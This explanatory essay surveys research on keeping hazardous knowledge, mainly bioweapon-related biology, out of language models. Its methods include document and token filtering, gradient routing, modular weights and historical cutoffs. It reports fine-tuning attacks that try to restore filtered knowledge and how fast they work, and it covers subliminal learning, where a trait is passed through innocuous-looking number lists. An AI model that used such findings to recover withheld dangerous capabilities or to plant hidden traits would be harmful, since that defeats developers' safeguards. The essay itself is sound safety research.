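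In the harder format, the filtered models did no better, or barely better, than guessing. They still did somewhat better than guessing on ordinary multiple choice, which could be due to leftover knowledge or test-taking skill. Their general scores barely changed, apart from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA that has no obvious connection with biology. If scores can move that much for unknown reasons, a drop of one or two points on MMLU doesn't mean much.

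These models were not strong reasoners to begin with, and none of the general tests requires a long argument. The experiment shows that a model can be trained without a subject and still keep its common sense and its ability to follow a passage. It can't show how leaving out a subject would affect a model that solves research problems.

O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about biological threats, and the models were still resistant to learning the subject after 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a method that scrambles how a finished model processes the subject. The knowledge therefore seemed to be missing from the filtered models, not just hidden.

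However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training documents would be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also gave no protection when someone supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and put a paper abstract containing the answer in each prompt, and the filtered models did well. This is a problem for safety, but it supports the idea of a small reasoner that looks things up, because the models could use a passage about a field left out of their training data. However, the researchers had designed the questions to be trivial for any non-expert with the abstract, so the test mainly measured reading, not reasoning about biology.

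### Smaller effects and finer filters

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model had learned so little about these weapons that filtering could not remove much knowledge. Scores on general exams, prose and code did not drop significantly.

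The researchers also found that dangerous text is hard to define. Their best classifier at recognising artificial examples of harmful documents was a large language model given written instructions. When they used it to check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the filtering stopped working, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

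Whole documents may also be too large a unit to filter. GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages, but it picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed single words and phrases. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to leave out medicine while keeping biology. Their classifier might cut "insert the catheter" from a page and leave the rest.

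The largest model trained this way predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent was only about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams. When asked about bone cysts, one model called them "a type of bacteria" and then kept repeating "bacteria". Scores fell slightly in biology but didn't fall in subjects outside biology and medicine.

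Estimates of how quickly a model can relearn a subject vary widely. *DETER* (2026) reports that a model with about a billion parameters and no medical documents in its training caught up with an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers after training on 100,000 tokens of them, about the length of a novel. It had probably learned mostly the style of such papers, since that is too little text to teach medicine. Also pushing the model away from medical text during pretraining raised the figure to about two million tokens, which is still small.

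Companies say little about whether they filter the training data for their best models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said in its documentation for an open model released that year that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien and colleagues observe that no developer has explained precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

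### Weights set aside for one subject

A developer can also keep the documents, try to confine what they teach to certain weights, and delete those weights later. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this on a model with 700 million parameters, using just 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to decide when training should use a small group of reserved neurons. After the researchers deleted these neurons and retrained the model on some virology text, its loss was 0.182 higher than before on text related to biological threats, but only 0.032 higher on ordinary web text.

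Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this method at Anthropic. They train on three kinds of text:

- Text labelled as belonging to the subject passes through the whole network but changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as unrelated passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
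- Text without a clear label trains everything.

Labelling mistakes therefore do less harm with this method than with filtering. In an experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers reserved some weights for Spanish and left part of the Spanish text unlabelled. Training on the unlabelled stories still mostly changed the Spanish weights, presumably because those weights were already the most useful for predicting Spanish. If a filter missed the same stories, the whole network would learn from them.

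They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, reserving some of its weights for biology. After they deleted these weights, the model was worse at biology than filtered models that were equally good at other subjects, even when the filter had also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. To catch up with an ordinary model in biology, the model had to train on 92 million tokens of biology, and the filtered models needed 85 to 92 million. These figures are far higher than the one in *DETER*, perhaps because an ordinary model trained on Wikipedia has already learned the style of Wikipedia articles, so the other models could catch up only by learning biology.

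Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave several subjects their own extra neurons in every layer. Their main test used a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and keeping or deleting each of the four modules gave 16 possible versions of the model from one training run. When half the text had no labels, deletion worked better than filtering. The method also worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

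All of these scores come from predicting text, not from doing tasks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so.

### Models from the past

Some researchers leave out everything written after a certain date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. It has no information about the First World War, antibiotics or computers, but they report that it does reasonably well on tests of language understanding. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models for older Polish, also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and several series with a new cutoff every year. Economists use the yearly models to test forecasts, because asking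 a model to predict a stock market crash isn't a fair test if its training data describes the crash.

TypewriterLM shows that a model can learn to handle language without a century of later knowledge, but it provides little evidence about harder reasoning because it was trained on a tenth as much text as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. If it reasons worse than a modern model, the cause could be the missing science or the shortage of text.

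Later knowledge can leak into the training data through a new preface to an old book or a scan with the wrong date. To look for leaks, researchers measure how well a model predicts descriptions of events from different years. Luo and colleagues built a collection of 2,344 events for such tests. A model with a real cutoff should predict later events less well, but new words and styles of writing may also contribute to the drop. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, therefore uses long chronicles compiled after the cutoff, with entries about years before and after it. The style should change much less from one year to the next in these chronicles. The paper also compares the results with those of a second model without the cutoff.

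Training a historical model to answer questions can also leak modern knowledge, because the usual training examples are modern. Luo and colleagues allow only words that appear in their historical sources. This rules out "television", but old words can still express a modern idea. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1913 is even less reliable. *Lüshi-1840* cites research arguing that neither prompts nor further training removes anachronisms.

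### Working out what was withheld

A perfect filter guarantees less than it seems to. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) treats the safe documents and the dangerous ones as independent samples. If training uses only the safe ones, the mutual information between the dangerous documents D and the finished weights W is

I(D; W) = 0

If a developer removes dangerous documents before training, the model's weights give no clue about which documents were removed. But the model may still be able to do what those documents describe, because it can learn the same things from safe text. For example, a model that has learned enough general biology and laboratory technique might work out a step that none of its training documents explained.

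Whether a model can work out what was left out of its training data depends on the kind of knowledge. Nobody can deduce a stranger's birthday, and *Wieszcz-XIX* cites evidence that making a model larger doesn't by itself fix its trouble with text from after its training period. But many scientific results follow from others. Roland and colleagues found that larger models fell further behind their unfiltered equivalents on a removed subject, but still did better on it than smaller models with the same subject removed. Better general language skills could explain some of this improvement, since text on a removed subject such as virology is still written in ordinary English.

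In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that models can combine clues scattered across their training data. In one of their five tasks, they trained a model on the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a number. The model could then say that the numbered city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. A filter that checks documents one at a time would not flag any of them, since each gives only a distance.

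The models sometimes worked out a pattern from training examples even when they failed with the same examples in the prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the method was unreliable, particularly with smaller models and complicated patterns. The researchers had also supplied many clues that all pointed to one simple answer. Clues to a laboratory procedure would be more scattered, and some of the steps might not appear anywhere.

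Later experiments found related abilities. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o was trained on descriptions of invented chatbots but no examples of their conversations, and could then identify at least one of the chatbots from sample replies. The paper also cites evidence that models trained to show a behaviour can describe it without having been given a description.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained on collections with no images labelled unsafe still produced some unsafe images. Stricter definitions of "safe" didn't eliminate them, and with real photographs from the web, the rate of unsafe images was 23.1%. An image generator might combine harmless elements into something harmful, but it also depends on a text encoder, a separately trained network that interprets the request and may have learned from unfiltered text.

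The filtering experiments provide little evidence about this danger because their models were too weak. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters and got fewer than half of the MMLU questions right. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might stop getting more effective as models grow, if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that slip through or from a handful in a prompt. A model that can search the web or run experiments could also learn the subject that way.

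### Traits hidden in numbers

Training data can also carry traits that no reader would notice. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats while it continued lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student model on the lists. The student often named cats as its favourite animal, although none of the lists mentioned animals. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

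It matters a great deal where the two models come from. Cloud and colleagues generally saw the effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and not when they came from different ones. They proved a result that helps explain why. Suppose the student has the teacher's original weights, and the teacher has since changed by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs differ by roughly JΔ, where J describes how each weight affects the output. A small step of training to match the teacher moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

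Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so this step can't move the student away from the teacher, even if the inputs are unrelated to what the teacher learned. This guarantee holds only if the student and teacher start with the same weights. In the cat experiment, the teacher just received an instruction, which doesn't change its weights, so the proof fits that experiment only loosely.

In the same research, a small network learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits by copying a trained network's responses to random noise. It copied only extra outputs that didn't stand for any digit. This too required the two networks to have the same starting weights. So a skill can pass between networks through data that seem to contain none of it.

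According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers have reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and have also reported it in Qwen and Gemma models of 7 and 4 billion parameters. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of further training that takes less computing because it adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service adjusts models, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for OpenAI's models. LoRA can't fully explain the effect if the digit experiment is right, because that network was trained without LoRA.

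Subliminal learning is not much of a threat to a model trained from random weights on human writing, since no teacher model shares its initial weights. It is a bigger problem when a model is trained on text written by a closely related model that was trained on the excluded subject. Even then, a laboratory procedure is probably harder to pass on than a liking for cats, because it contains many exact details.

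### Subjects that the rest of science needs

Filtering works best on subjects with clear boundaries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says filtering seems better at limiting harmful abilities that depend on broad areas of knowledge than at preventing narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere in its training data.

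But dangerous biology shares most of its content with ordinary biology. The list of terms in *Deep Ignorance* includes "bioinformatics" and "T4 DNA ligase", an enzyme that laboratories routinely use to join pieces of DNA. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology, and Rathi and Radford saw a small loss in biology performance even when they removed medical content word by word. Anthropic accepts that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

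If developers remove only the most dangerous details, the model keeps the genetics, immunology and laboratory methods from which it might work those details out. Removing the supporting science too makes the model less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers, and probably worse at reasoning about living things. Removing only the details looks good in current models partly because they aren't yet very good at working out what was removed.

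Successfully leaving out one subject is also weak evidence that all of them could be left out. A model trained without virology can still learn to weigh evidence by training on medicine, history or physics, and virology can likewise make up for leaving out medicine. A model might therefore need many subjects without needing any particular one.
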